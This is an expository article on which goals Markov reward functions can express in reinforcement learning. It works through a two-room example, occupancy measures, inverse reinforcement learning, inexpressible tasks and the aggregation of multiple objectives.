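# What Markov reward functions can and cannot express

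## Rewards, policies and the reward that makes every policy optimal

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from reward. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, called the reward, which it gradually learns to increase by adjusting its behavior. The reward represents the goal, so a chess program might get 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and a delivery robot might lose a little for every second on the road. In the standard theory, the reward depends only on the current situation and what the agent does in it, not on how the agent got there. Theorists call this a Markov reward, after the mathematician Andrey Markov, who studied processes in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state.

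The restriction makes good behavior much easier to compute, but it leaves open which goals a designer can write down in this form. It also matters when people say that animals, firms and computer programs behave as they do because they are maximizing some reward. Whether that claim could be false depends a good deal on what counts as a reward.

### The two-room world

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, a rule for where the agent starts, a reward function, and a discount factor γ, which sets how much less a delayed reward counts. The environment is everything in the MDP except the reward function. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) holds the environment fixed and varies the reward, which is the natural way to find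 out what rewards can do.

An environment with two rooms, A and B, is enough to illustrate most of the important points. In each room, the agent can choose "stay", which leaves it there, or "switch", which always moves it to the other room. It starts in either room with equal probability, and the discount factor is 0.9.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, which here is the room. "Switch on every third step" is not stationary because it depends on the number of steps taken. A deterministic policy never randomizes. With two rooms and two actions in each, exactly four policies are both deterministic and stationary: always stay, always switch, settle in A (stay in A, switch out of B) and settle in B.

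Now suppose that room A gives a reward of 1 per step and room B gives 0. An agent that starts in B and settles in A receives 0 and then 1 at every later step. The discount factor multiplies each reward by 0.9 for every step of delay, and the return is the sum of these discounted rewards, here 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. If the agent starts in A, the return is 10. The value of a policy, written J(π), is its expected return from the start, so settling in A has value 9.5. Always staying has a return of 10 or 0 depending on the coin, so its value is 5. Always switching also has value 5, since the agent is in A every other step and the coin decides which steps those are. Settling in B gives a single reward of 1 if the agent starts in A and nothing otherwise, so its value is 0.5. An optimal policy is one with the highest value, which here is settling in A.

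### Value as a count of visits

There is a quicker route to these numbers, and most of the theory rests on it. Take one state and one action, and add up the probabilities that the policy takes that action in that state at step 0, step 1, step 2 and so on, discounting as before:

d(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(state s and action a at step t)

These totals, one for each pair of state and action, make up the policy's occupancy measure. Its value is then the sum of reward times occupancy:

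J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · d(s, a)

The proof starts from expected return, which is the sum, over all steps and state-action pairs, of the discounted probability of each pair times its reward. The reward for a pair is the same at every step and after every history, so it can be factored out of the sum over steps, and the remaining sum is the pair's occupancy. This step relies on the Markov restriction, because if the reward for staying in A could depend on what happened earlier, there would be no single R(s, a) to factor out.

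For the two-room world the occupancies are as follows.

| Policy | A, stay | A, switch | B, stay | B, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Always switch | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Settle in A | 9.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Settle in B | 0 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 0 |

Each row sums to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − γ) = 10. Some papers, such as *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025), multiply the entries by 1 − γ so that each row sums to 1 and forms a probability distribution. We can use the table to evaluate a new reward without another simulation. For example, if we keep the reward for being in A and subtract 0.2 for each switch, the rewards for the four columns are 1, 0.8, 0 and −0.2. Multiplying each entry by its column's reward and adding along each row gives values of 5, 3, 9.4 and 0.4.

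So value is linear in occupancy but not in the policy. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for staying in either room, so that settling in A and settling in B each have value 9.5. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities gives an agent that stays or switches at random on every step, which has a value of only 5. If the agent instead tosses a coin once at the start to choose one of the two policies and then sticks with it, it averages their occupancies and the value remains 9.5. Skalse and colleagues make the same point with a hallway, where picking a direction and sticking to it is very different from picking again at every step.

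The agent that tosses a coin at the start has to remember the toss, so its policy is not stationary. But some stationary policy has the same occupancies. It takes each action in a room with probability equal to that action's occupancy divided by the room's total occupancy. Here, the probability of staying is 4.75/5 = 0.95 in every room. The same division works for any policy, so memory can't increase the value an agent achieves under a Markov reward.

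Nor does randomizing, though this takes another step to see. Not every set of four numbers is a possible occupancy measure, because the visits have to add up. The total occupancy of room A must equal the chance of starting there plus 0.9 times the occupancy of everything that leads into A:

d(A, stay) + d(A, switch) = 0.5 + 0.9 · [d(A, stay) + d(B, switch)]

Room B has its own equation. In general, such equations, together with the requirement that no occupancy be negative, define a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. Milosevic and Scherf note that maximizing reward is a linear program on this polytope, which means finding the point where a linear function is highest. In the two-room world, the polytope is a flat figure whose four corners are the four rows of the table.

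A linear function on such a figure always reaches its maximum at some corner, and the corners are deterministic policies. With four unknown occupancies and two equations, at least two occupancies must be zero at any corner. Neither room can have a total of zero, because the agent may start in either one, so each room has exactly one action in use. Some deterministic stationary policy is therefore always optimal, and a randomizing policy can at best tie with it. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) uses a corner argument of this sort for agents that maximize average reward per step and proves the discounted case separately.

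### The reward hypothesis

The idea that a sum of numbers can capture a goal usually rests on the reward hypothesis, a conjecture by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, trace it to a 2004 statement. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum" of a single number, called the reward, that the agent receives.

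That is a very large claim, and as it stands a rather informal one. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, turned it into a question with a thought experiment. Alice, a designer, has a task in mind. Bob, a learner, will maximize whatever reward Alice supplies. Is there always a Markov reward that gets the task across? (Bowling and colleagues later answered a more general version with a list of axioms that a goal must satisfy.)

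The answer depends on how much of the task Alice wants to convey. If she only needs the right policy to be optimal, she can use either reward for being in room A, with or without the switching penalty, because settling in A is optimal under both. But the two rewards rank the other policies differently. Without the penalty, always staying and always switching are both worth 5. With it, always staying is worth 5 and always switching is worth 3. If Alice wants a particular ranking of all the policies, at most one of these rewards can be right.

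Rankings matter because learning is imperfect, and Bob may end up with a policy that is only decent. Abel and colleagues give the example of a small grid with a goal in one cell and a fire in another. "Reach the goal as fast as possible" identifies the best behavior, but it doesn't specify whether walking straight into the fire is worse than standing at the start forever. Most designers would have a preference between the two. A reward that gets the whole ranking right also gets the optimal policy right, but the fee shows that the converse is false.

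Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 has no meaning apart from the preferences over policies that the reward function induces. For example, if we double every reward in the two-room world and then add 3, each policy's value J becomes 2J + 30, because the occupancies sum to 10, but the ranking of the policies stays the same.

### Two rewards that fit too easily

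So far we have started with a task and looked for a reward that expresses it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behavior instead, and tries to infer what an agent wants from what it does. An observer records a policy and looks for a reward that rationalizes it, meaning a reward under which that policy is optimal. But many rewards rationalize the same policy.

If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy has value 0, so every policy is optimal, including policies that randomize and policies with memory. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) credits this observation to Ng and Russell's 2000 work on inverse reinforcement learning. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes from this that no single experiment can establish that an agent's reward is anything other than a constant.

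A reward is degenerate if it gives every policy the same value, which can be hard to see from the reward itself. Suppose the agent receives −1 for staying in A, −10 for leaving A, 0 for staying in B and 9 for leaving B. The table gives all four policies a value of −5, even though this reward seems to favor some actions over others. To see why, assign the number 10 to room A and 0 to room B. Each reward equals 0.9 times the next room's number minus the current room's number, where 0.9 is the discount factor. When the discounted rewards are added up, everything cancels except the subtracted number of the start room, which averages 5 and which no policy can influence.

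Even if constant rewards are excluded, every deterministic stationary policy is optimal for some reward. Some papers, such as *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), exclude constant rewards by stipulation, which one might defend on the grounds that nobody means a degenerate reward when they say that an agent is maximizing something. Any deterministic stationary policy also has a policy-matching reward, which is 1 whenever the agent does what that policy would do in the current state and 0 otherwise. For "always switch", this reward is 1 per switch, and the values are 10 for always switching, 0 for always staying and 0.5 for each of the other two policies.

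The matched policy earns a reward of 1 on every step, the maximum possible. Any policy that differs from it in a state it reaches earns 0 instead of 1 the first time the two act differently, so the matched policy is strictly better. If two policies differ only in states that neither reaches, they earn the same reward. For example, if the agent always started in room A, "always stay" and "settle in A" would behave identically, and no reward could separate them. Choosing the start room by coin toss removes this problem, since every policy then starts in each room some of the time.

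Versions of this result appear regularly. Skalse and colleagues use an equivalent reward, which is 0 for the policy's own actions and −1 for all others. They extend this to randomizing policies by giving 0 to any action the policy takes with nonzero probability, which makes the policy optimal but not uniquely so. If every action has nonzero probability in every state, the reward is zero everywhere. *Unsupervised Behavior Extraction via Random Intent Priors* (2023) proves the result for tasks of fixed length, with the same condition about states reached.

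*From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026) shows that if a policy is optimal under some reward, adding a bonus for that policy's actions, however small, makes it uniquely optimal in every state. Every policy is optimal under the zero reward, so any policy can be made uniquely optimal this way. For example, a reward of a thousandth of a point per switch, which is hardly distinguishable from no reward, makes constant switching strictly better than every other policy.

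Suppose an observer sees an agent change rooms at every step and says that it is maximizing a reward. This is true, because the matching reward for "always switch" makes that behavior optimal. It would also be true if the agent stayed put, under a different matching reward, or wandered at random, under the zero reward. Because the claim fits every behavior, it can't be used to predict any particular one. The observer could use the matching reward for "always switch" to predict more switching, but only by assuming that the agent's policy is stationary. Under that assumption, "it always switches" gives the same prediction without mentioning reward.

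All of this assumes that the agent maximizes reward competently. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption and find that the observer can infer even less about the reward, because more than one combination of planning method and reward can produce the same policy.

The claim that an agent maximizes a reward can be tested if the reward is specified in advance. For example, only one of the four policies fits the hypothesis that the agent maximizes its discounted time in room A, and a single step out of room A refutes it. But if the claim is only that the agent maximizes some reward, an observer who may choose the reward after seeing the behavior can always find one that fits.

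## Asking for the same action in every state

A robot moves on a grid. The state is its position, and the actions are left, right, up and down. Its task is to always move in the same direction, whichever one it is, so four deterministic policies are acceptable, one for each direction. Abel and colleagues use this as a simple example of a task that no Markov reward expresses. No choice of rewards gives all four of these policies higher values than every other policy.

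Moving up in a given cell is correct if the robot also moves up everywhere else, but wrong if it moves down everywhere else. This is difficult to express with a Markov reward, which assigns one number to moving up in that cell whatever the robot does in the others.

### A proof with two states

The smallest version of the problem has two states, X and Y. The agent alternates between them whatever it does, and in each state it chooses action 1 or action 2. Policy "12" takes action 1 in X and action 2 in Y, and "21" does the reverse. Abel and colleagues accept only these two policies, so the agent has to act differently in the two states. This is equivalent to requiring the same action in both states, because swapping the names of the two actions in Y turns one task into the other.

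The agent's choices don't affect where it goes, so the discounted number of visits to each state is fixed. Call these numbers n(X) and n(Y). If the agent starts in X and the discount factor is 0.9, they are about 5.26 and 4.74. The policy that takes action i in X and action j in Y has value n(X)·R(X, i) + n(Y)·R(Y, j), and therefore

J(12) + J(21) = J(11) + J(22)

because each side contains each of the four rewards exactly once, with the same weights. If 12 and 21 were both better than 11 and 22, the left side would be larger than the right. So no Markov reward puts both acceptable policies on top.

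In the two-room world the agent's actions do change where it goes, and the plain sums no longer match. Different weights repair the argument. Suppose the task is to take the same action in both rooms, so that "always stay" and "always switch" are acceptable and the two settling policies are not. From the table of occupancies,

0.95 · J(always stay) + 0.05 · J(always switch) = 0.5 · J(settle in A) + 0.5 · J(settle in B)

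for every reward. An average of the two acceptable values equals an average of the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable values can't both be higher.

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that a coincidence of this kind is the only obstacle to separating acceptable policies from unacceptable ones. The convex hull of a set of occupancy measures is the set of all their weighted averages. Some reward puts all the acceptable policies above a threshold and all the others below it exactly when the convex hulls of the two groups' occupancy measures have no point in common. In the two-room world, the hulls are the two diagonals of a four-cornered figure, which cross. Miura also suggests reading such tasks as violations of the independence axiom, a standard assumption about rational choice under risk.

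### What counts as a task

Abel and colleagues consider three kinds of task. The simplest is a set of acceptable policies, for which Alice sorts the deterministic stationary policies into good and bad. The second is a partial order on policies, in which she ranks some as great, some as decent, and some as to be avoided, and has no view about the rest. The third is a partial order on trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. With this, she can include a fallback in her request, such as getting to the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, reaching an intermediate point in under twenty.

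When the task is an order, a reward expresses it if the values of the policies, or the returns of the trajectories, follow the order Alice gave. For a set of acceptable policies, there are two criteria. Under the equal criterion, all acceptable policies must tie for the highest value, with every other policy strictly below. Under the range criterion, acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable policy.

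The range criterion is easier to satisfy than the equal criterion. In the alternating example, suppose that every policy except 22 is acceptable. A reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 gives 11 a value of 10, 12 a value of 5.26, 21 a value of 4.74, and 22 a value of 0, which meets the range criterion. No reward can meet the equal criterion, because if 11, 12 and 21 all have the same value, the equation above gives 22 that value too. Abel and colleagues treat the equal criterion as standard, partly because it makes a set of acceptable policies a partial order with just two tiers.

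A Markov reward cannot express the task of acting differently in the two states under either criterion, because the proof only assumed that both good policies beat both bad ones. It also cannot express the task as an order on trajectories. A two-step trajectory from X has return R(X, i) + 0.9·R(Y, j), so the returns of the two trajectories that repeat an action add up to the same total as the returns of the two that switch actions.

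### Which ties a reward forces

Abel and colleagues describe another failure with a less interesting cause. Suppose the agent never gets to Y, and Alice accepts 21 but not 22. No reward can separate these policies, since they differ only in a state that neither reaches. Miura excludes such cases by calling a task consistent only if no acceptable policy has the same occupancies as an unacceptable one. Accepting both policies would make no observable difference to Alice.

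She can't use that workaround when the agent visits both states, because all four policies then behave differently and she could tell them apart by watching. Here the failure comes from entailment, since a reward that makes 12 and 21 optimal also makes 11 and 22 optimal.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give a rule for which sets of policies can be the optimal policies of a reward. If each state has a non-empty list of allowed actions, then the policies that take only allowed actions, including those that randomize among them, are exactly the optimal policies of some reward. Conversely, the optimal policies of any reward have this form. We can call this the product rule, because the number of deterministic optimal policies is the product of the lengths of the lists.

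To prove one direction, we can give a reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for all others. The optimal policies are then the ones that take only allowed actions. For the other direction, under any reward, an optimal policy always takes an action with the highest expected return, assuming optimal behavior afterwards. This return depends on the state and the action, but not on which optimal policy the agent follows elsewhere. So if we take some choices from one optimal policy and the rest from another, the result is also optimal.

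Suppose the robot may start in any cell. If all four single-direction policies are optimal, then all four directions are optimal in every cell, so every policy is optimal. Only a degenerate reward has this result. On a three-by-three grid, it would make all 4⁹ = 262,144 deterministic policies optimal, when Alice wanted only four.

Abel and colleagues have a more natural example in a blog post about their paper. A robot has to go all the way around an obstacle, either clockwise or counterclockwise. If both circuits are optimal, so is a policy that goes clockwise in one cell and counterclockwise in the next, and this policy can leave the robot shuttling between two neighboring cells forever. Whether "clockwise" is a good move depends on which way the robot was already going, and the robot's position doesn't include that. (Adding the first direction to the state would fix this.)

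The product rule also means that no Markov reward can make a random policy the only optimal one. For example, as Skalse and Abate point out, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because always playing rock would be optimal too.

The rule assumes that every policy reaches every state. Suppose the agent starts in X, action 1 keeps it there forever, and action 2 takes it to Y. Let the reward be −1 for action 2 in Y and 0 otherwise. Then 11, 12 and 21 all have value 0, and 22 has a negative value. The reward therefore makes exactly the first three policies optimal, even though they don't correspond to any pair of lists. This is possible because the action a policy specifies in Y doesn't affect its value if the policy never reaches Y.

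When every policy reaches every state, we can count the sets of deterministic policies that are expressible under the equal criterion. With two states and two actions, there are four policies and 15 non-empty sets of them. Each state's list can be {1}, {2} or {1, 2}, so only 3 × 3 = 9 of the 15 sets are expressible. The other six are {12, 21}, {11, 22} and the four sets that leave out exactly one policy. With three states and two actions, there are eight policies and 255 non-empty sets, of which only 3³ = 27 are expressible.

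The range criterion allows many more sets. If the agent alternates between two states whatever it does, 13 of the 15 sets are expressible, all except {12, 21} and {11, 22}. If it cycles through three states in a fixed order, 103 of 255 are expressible, which is still less than half. Much of the loss under the equal criterion therefore comes from requiring exact ties, which a designer may not need.

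### Finding a reward when one exists

For a particular task, Alice can use a linear program instead of reasoning about lists or hulls. Abel and colleagues show that solving it either yields a suitable reward or proves that none exists. This works because value is linear in the rewards as well as in the occupancies.

Suppose Alice wants "settle in A" to be the only optimal policy in the two-room world. Let a, b, c and d be the unknown rewards for staying in A, switching out of A, staying in B and switching out of B, respectively. The first step is to list the fringe, which consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state. Here the fringe consists of "always stay", which differs from "settle in A" only in room B, and "always switch", which differs only in room A. "Settle in B" differs in both rooms, so it isn't on the fringe.

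The second step is to compute the occupancies of the acceptable policies and of the fringe. We already have them in the table. The third step is to require that the acceptable policy beat each fringe policy by at least some gap ε:

9.5a + 0.5d ≥ 5a + 5c + ε

9.5a + 0.5d ≥ 5b + 5d + ε

If there were several acceptable policies, we would also add equations that set their values equal. The program then finds the rewards that maximize ε. If the maximum is positive, those rewards express the task, and if it is zero, no reward does.

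The gap is needed because linear programs can't include strict inequalities. Without it, the zero reward would satisfy every constraint. The rewards also need bounds, say −1 and 1, because doubling all of them doubles the gap. With these bounds, the best choice is a = d = 1 and b = c = −1, which gives a gap of 10. Settling in A then has value 10, always staying and always switching both have value 0, and settling in B has value −10.

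We never required the program to make settling in B worse, but its value came out lower anyway, and Abel and colleagues prove that this always happens. This is because any policy can be made optimal by changing its action in one state at a time without ever lowering its value. If we start from an acceptable policy, these changes can't take us out of the acceptable set, because the first policy outside it would be on the fringe and have a lower value. The optimal policy we reach is therefore acceptable. If we start from an unacceptable policy, the changes must at some point take us into the acceptable set, and the last policy before that is on the fringe. The starting policy is therefore no better than some fringe policy, so it is worse than every acceptable one.

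This argument also gives a quick test. If some reward ranks all the acceptable policies above all the others, then it must be possible to get from any acceptable policy to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, with every policy along the way also acceptable. The policies 12 and 21 differ in both states, so every such path between them passes through 11 or 22, which are not acceptable, and no reward can express the task. The test doesn't depend on the transition probabilities or the discount factor. Abel and colleagues likewise find that Alice can't make the task expressible by choosing either of these herself.

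The running time is polynomial in the size of the task. With |S| states and |A| actions, each acceptable policy has |S|·(|A| − 1) neighbors, so the fringe is at most that many times as long as the list Alice supplies. (The paper's bound omits the number of states, but the conclusion is the same.) The list can be very long, though. A complete ranking of the deterministic policies on a three-by-three grid has 262,144 entries, and a method that is polynomial in the length of such a ranking is not fast in practice.

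The method also requires that Alice can use any number as a reward. Abel and colleagues prove that if she can only use a fixed finite set of values, such as 0 and 1, finding a reward for a partial order on policies becomes NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their proof translates a standard logic puzzle into a reward-design problem. The puzzle is to assign "true" or "false" to some variables so that, in every clause on a list, at least one of three statements holds.

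In the translation, the agent makes one choice and then lands in a final state. Every variable has two final states, one for "true" and one for "false", and the order on policies forces one of them to have reward 1 and the other 0. Each clause becomes an action that leads with equal chance to the final states for its three statements, and this action must be better than an action worth 0. A reward that fits the order is therefore a solution to the puzzle. If Alice could use fractions, she could meet every requirement without solving the puzzle by giving all these states a reward of one half.

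Abel, Dabney and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, suggest another use for the algorithm. When it finds no reward, the description of the state may leave out something the task depends on, as the robot's position leaves out its direction of travel.

Another experiment tested whether an agent could learn from a reward produced by the linear program. It used the small grid with a goal and a fire, and on each step the agent had a 35% chance of slipping sideways. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious: in the cells next to the fire, the agent chose a direction at right angles to the one that made progress and waited for a slip to carry it forward. The agent learned with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state by trial and error. Each of the 50 runs had 250 episodes of ten steps.

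With the designed reward, the learner quickly arrived at one of the two acceptable policies. With the usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it ended up slightly further from them. The usual reward expresses a different task, under which that much caution isn't optimal, and the designed reward was computed from the same policies used to judge the results, so the comparison doesn't show that the usual reward is worse. The experiment confirms that an ordinary learner can recover Alice's task from the reward alone, at least on a grid with a dozen cells.

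### One task in two environments

So far Alice has known exactly how Bob's environment works. If she isn't sure, she can pool the constraints from every environment she considers possible into one linear program, which will find a single reward that works in all of them if one exists. But there may be no such reward, even if the task is expressible in each environment separately.

Abel and colleagues' example is essentially the two-room world with numbered buttons. The task is to press button 1 in room A and button 2 in room B. In one environment, button 1 means "stay" and button 2 means "switch", so the task amounts to settling in A. In the other environment the buttons are reversed, and the same presses settle the agent in B. If Alice has to use a state-only reward, she must make A more rewarding than B in the first environment and B more rewarding than A in the second, and no single reward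 function can do both.

This result depends on the restriction to state-only rewards. The policy-matching reward for the correct presses works in both environments because it gives 0 for allowed actions and −1 for the rest, regardless of where the actions lead. The same kind of reward works for any task that satisfies the product rule, provided that every policy reaches every state.

Abel and colleagues suspect that similar conflicts arise for rewards that depend on actions, and such a conflict is easy to construct for orders on policies. Take the alternating states X and Y again, and suppose Alice wants 11 to be best, 12 and 21 to tie in the middle, and 22 to be worst. Let x be the extra reward for choosing action 1 rather than action 2 in X, and y the extra reward for doing so in Y. If Bob starts in X, each visit to Y comes one step after a visit to X, so the tie requires x = 0.9y. If he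 starts in Y, the tie requires y = 0.9x. Either condition can be met alone, but together they force x and y to be zero, which makes all four policies tie. Alice therefore can't write a reward for this order without knowing where Bob starts.

### How common the failures are

Abel and colleagues prove in their main theorem that, for each of the three kinds of task, there is at least one environment with a task that no Markov reward expresses. Later descriptions sometimes make a stronger claim. For example, Abel and Ho, two of the original authors, restate the result informally as the claim that every finite environment has some set of acceptable policies that Markov rewards can't express.

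Taken literally, this is false. If there is only one state, a policy is a choice of action, and Alice can express any set of acceptable actions by giving them a reward of 1 and the others 0. But the stronger claim is nearly right. Whenever at least two states offer a choice of actions, we can pick two policies that differ in exactly two states and declare only those acceptable. Changing one into the other one state at a time means passing through an unacceptable policy, so no reward expresses the task, whatever the rest of the environment is like.

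Abel and colleagues estimated how many tasks fail by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each data point and running the algorithm on each set. Their standard environment had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95, with two acceptable policies per set. They varied the numbers of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, and the spread of the set, which is roughly how much the acceptable policies differ.

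In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible. Clearly more sets were expressible under the range criterion than under the equal criterion. The expressible fraction fell as the sets got larger and as they became more spread out. The authors found the effect of spread the most striking, but they caution that the trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

The product rule gives a reason to expect both declines. Four states and three actions give 81 deterministic policies. If every policy reaches every state, a single acceptable policy is always expressible. A pair is expressible under the equal criterion only if its members differ in exactly one state, which is true of one in ten random pairs. Only one in 790 random sets of three is expressible, and no set of five is, because five is not a product of list lengths between 1 and 3. Sets whose policies differ in more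 states are also less likely to be expressible, because more mixtures of those policies have to be optimal too.

Most tasks people give to learning agents have more structure than a random pair of policies, so these fractions don't estimate how likely a designer is to run into trouble. Some structured tasks still can't be expressed with a Markov reward function, including "go around in either direction."

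## Balancing two objectives

A Markov reward also cannot express some compromises. Suppose an agent works for two people, Carol and Dan, and has three options. Carol's favorite is worth 1 to her and 0 to him, which we write as (1, 0). Dan's favorite is (0, 1), and a compromise is (0.4, 0.4).

The simplest way to reduce two objectives to one is linear scalarization, which multiplies each objective by a weight and adds the results. With weights w₁ and w₂, the favorites score w₁ and w₂, and the compromise scores 0.4(w₁ + w₂). If the weights are non-negative and not both zero, the larger one is at least 0.5(w₁ + w₂), so one of the favorites beats the compromise. But a designer may well want to maximize what the worse-off person gets, in which case the compromise scores 0.4 and each favorite scores 0. Weights of −1 and −1 would also select the compromise, but only because it gives Carol and Dan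 the least in total.

Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between the two favorites. Each person then gets 0.5 on average, which is better for both than the compromise. The toss's weighted score is the average of w₁ and w₂, so it matches the better favorite only if the weights are equal, in which case all three tie. Under a weighted sum, the coin toss can therefore be one of the best options but never the only one. This follows from the independence axiom, under which a toss between two equally good options is as good as either one.

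The two-room world has the same problem. Suppose Carol gets 1 for every step the agent spends in room A and Dan gets 1 for every step in room B. Settling in A is worth 9.5 to Carol and 0.5 to Dan, settling in B is worth 0.5 to Carol and 9.5 to Dan, and always staying and always switching are each worth 5 to both. The best deterministic policies for the worse-off person are therefore "always stay" and "always switch", the pair that no Markov reward can single out.

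### Why only weighted sums work

Skalse and Abate prove that if no weighted sum can express a ranking of this kind, no other Markov reward can either. Expressing a ranking here means reproducing the order of all policies, including those that randomize.

They start with several Markov rewards R₁, …, Rₖ that share a discount factor. Each policy then has several values, J₁(π), …, Jₖ(π). A multi-objective ranking is any rule that ranks the policies using only these values. Their Theorem 1 is that if some Markov reward expresses the ranking in a given environment, then so does

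R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₖRₖ(s, a)

for some weights, which may be negative. The converse is immediate, so the expressible rankings are exactly the linear ones.

The proof relies on ties between policies. If two policies have the same values J₁, …, Jₖ, the ranking must treat them as equal, and so must any reward that expresses it. For example, always staying and always switching are both worth 5 to Carol and 5 to Dan, so a reward that penalizes switching can't express any ranking based only on Carol's and Dan's values. Since value is linear in occupancy, the value of a reward that expresses the ranking can't change along any direction in which J₁, …, Jₖ all stay the same. By a standard result in linear algebra, that value must be a weighted sum of J₁, …, Jₖ, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

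The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem about groups of people in 1955. Suppose a group and each of its members maximize expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, a condition called Pareto indifference. Then the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, plus a constant. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, notes that Pareto indifference allows negative weights, so the group may want the opposite of what a sociopath wants. The theorem also requires everyone to agree on the probabilities.

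Skalse and Abate connect the two theorems by treating each possible history as an outcome and its return under each reward as one member's utility. But Harsanyi's theorem assumes finitely many outcomes and applies Pareto indifference to every lottery over them. An environment can have infinitely many histories, and its policies produce only some of the possible lotteries. In the two-room world, for instance, no policy can make the agent more likely to start in A. Harsanyi's conclusion doesn't always hold under these weaker assumptions, but Theorem 1 shows that it does for Markov rewards, whose values are linear in occupancy.

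### Priorities, minimums and thresholds

A lexicographic objective ranks policies by the first reward and uses the second only to break ties, as a dictionary uses the second letter of a word. Suppose the first priority is time in room A and the second is to avoid switching. If J₂ is minus the discounted number of switches, the four deterministic policies have these values:

| Policy | Time in A | Minus switches |
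|---|---|---|
| Settle in A | 9.5 | −0.5 |
| Always stay | 5 | 0 |
| Always switch | 5 | −10 |
| Settle in B | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The table lists them in lexicographic order. By Theorem 1, we only need to consider rewards of 1 per step in A with some penalty per switch. With no penalty, always staying ties with always switching, though it should rank higher. With a penalty of 0.2, the four policies are in the right order, but some randomizing policies are misplaced. For example, a policy that always stays in B and leaves A about once in a thousand steps has values of about 4.955 and −0.005. It should rank below always switching, because 4.955 is less than 5, but its weighted value is 4.954 and that of always switching is only 3. A smaller penalty doesn't help, because a policy that leaves A even more rarely will be misplaced in the same way.

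Skalse and Abate show that lexicographic rankings fail in this way whenever two of the rewards are non-degenerate and their rankings of policies are neither identical nor exact opposites. Otherwise, any two policies that tie on the first non-degenerate reward also tie on all the later ones, so that reward alone determines the ranking.

The max-min objective ranks policies by their lowest value on any of the rewards. In the Carol and Dan example, this score rises from 0.5 to 5 and falls back to 0.5 as we shift the occupancies gradually from settling in B to settling in A. The value of a Markov reward is linear in the occupancies, so it can't rise and then fall along the way. Skalse and Abate make an exception for the case where one reward has the lowest value under every policy, so that the others never matter.

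Their corollary omits another exception, which occurs when all the rewards rank policies identically. Any one of them then expresses the ranking by minimum value. For example, suppose the first reward is 1 in A and −1 in B, and the second is twice the first. The first has the lower value for policies that spend more time in A than in B, and the second has the lower value for policies that spend more time in B than in A. Neither is always lowest, but the minimum still increases whenever the first value does, so the first reward expresses the ranking.

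A threshold-counting objective sets a target for each reward and ranks policies by how many targets they meet. With three targets, there are at most four possible scores. But a policy's value under a Markov reward changes gradually as the policy does, so unless all policies tie, there are infinitely many different values. A Markov reward can therefore express the ranking only when all policies meet the same targets, in which case a degenerate reward expresses it.

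### When a heavy enough weight will do

If the designer only cares about which policy is optimal, strict priorities are no longer a problem. In the two-room example, any fee below 9 makes settling in A the only optimal policy.

This works in any finite MDP because there are only finitely many deterministic policies. Let δ be the smallest non-zero difference between any two of them on the first objective, and let D be the largest difference on the second. If the weight on the first objective is more than D/δ times the weight on the second, no gain on the second can make up for a loss on the first. The weighted reward then ranks all the deterministic policies correctly, and its optimal policies are exactly the lexicographically optimal ones. In the two-room world, δ is 4.5 and D is 10, so a weight of 2.3 on time in A is enough, which corresponds to a fee of about 0.43. The weighted reward still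 can't rank all the randomizing policies correctly, because their differences on the first objective can be arbitrarily small.

How large the weight must be depends on the environment. If we change the transition probabilities, δ may shrink, and a weight that was large enough before may be too small.

We can instead keep the priorities separate. The usual argument for a single utility function assumes continuity, meaning that if p is at least as good as q and q is at least as good as r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q. In 1954, Melvin Hausner showed that without this axiom, the other standard axioms still lead to expected utilities, but the utilities are vectors compared lexicographically. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this result to sequences of decisions.

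They also identify a natural case in which two components are enough. Suppose one outcome is so bad that even a tiny chance of it is worse than any lottery over safe outcomes. This violates continuity, because if p and q are both safe and p is better, mixing any chance of disaster into p makes it worse than q. The agent first minimizes the probability of disaster and then, among equally safe policies, maximizes expected reward. Early rewards count only in proportion to the chance that the rest of the history is safe, because all histories containing a disaster are equally bad.

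Shakerinava and colleagues call an MDP with such rewards a lexicographic MDP. They prove that if every component is discounted, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal from every starting state, as with a single reward. (Constrained objectives, by contrast, may require the agent to randomize.) They acknowledge that a single reward may suffice when the environment is known and fixed.

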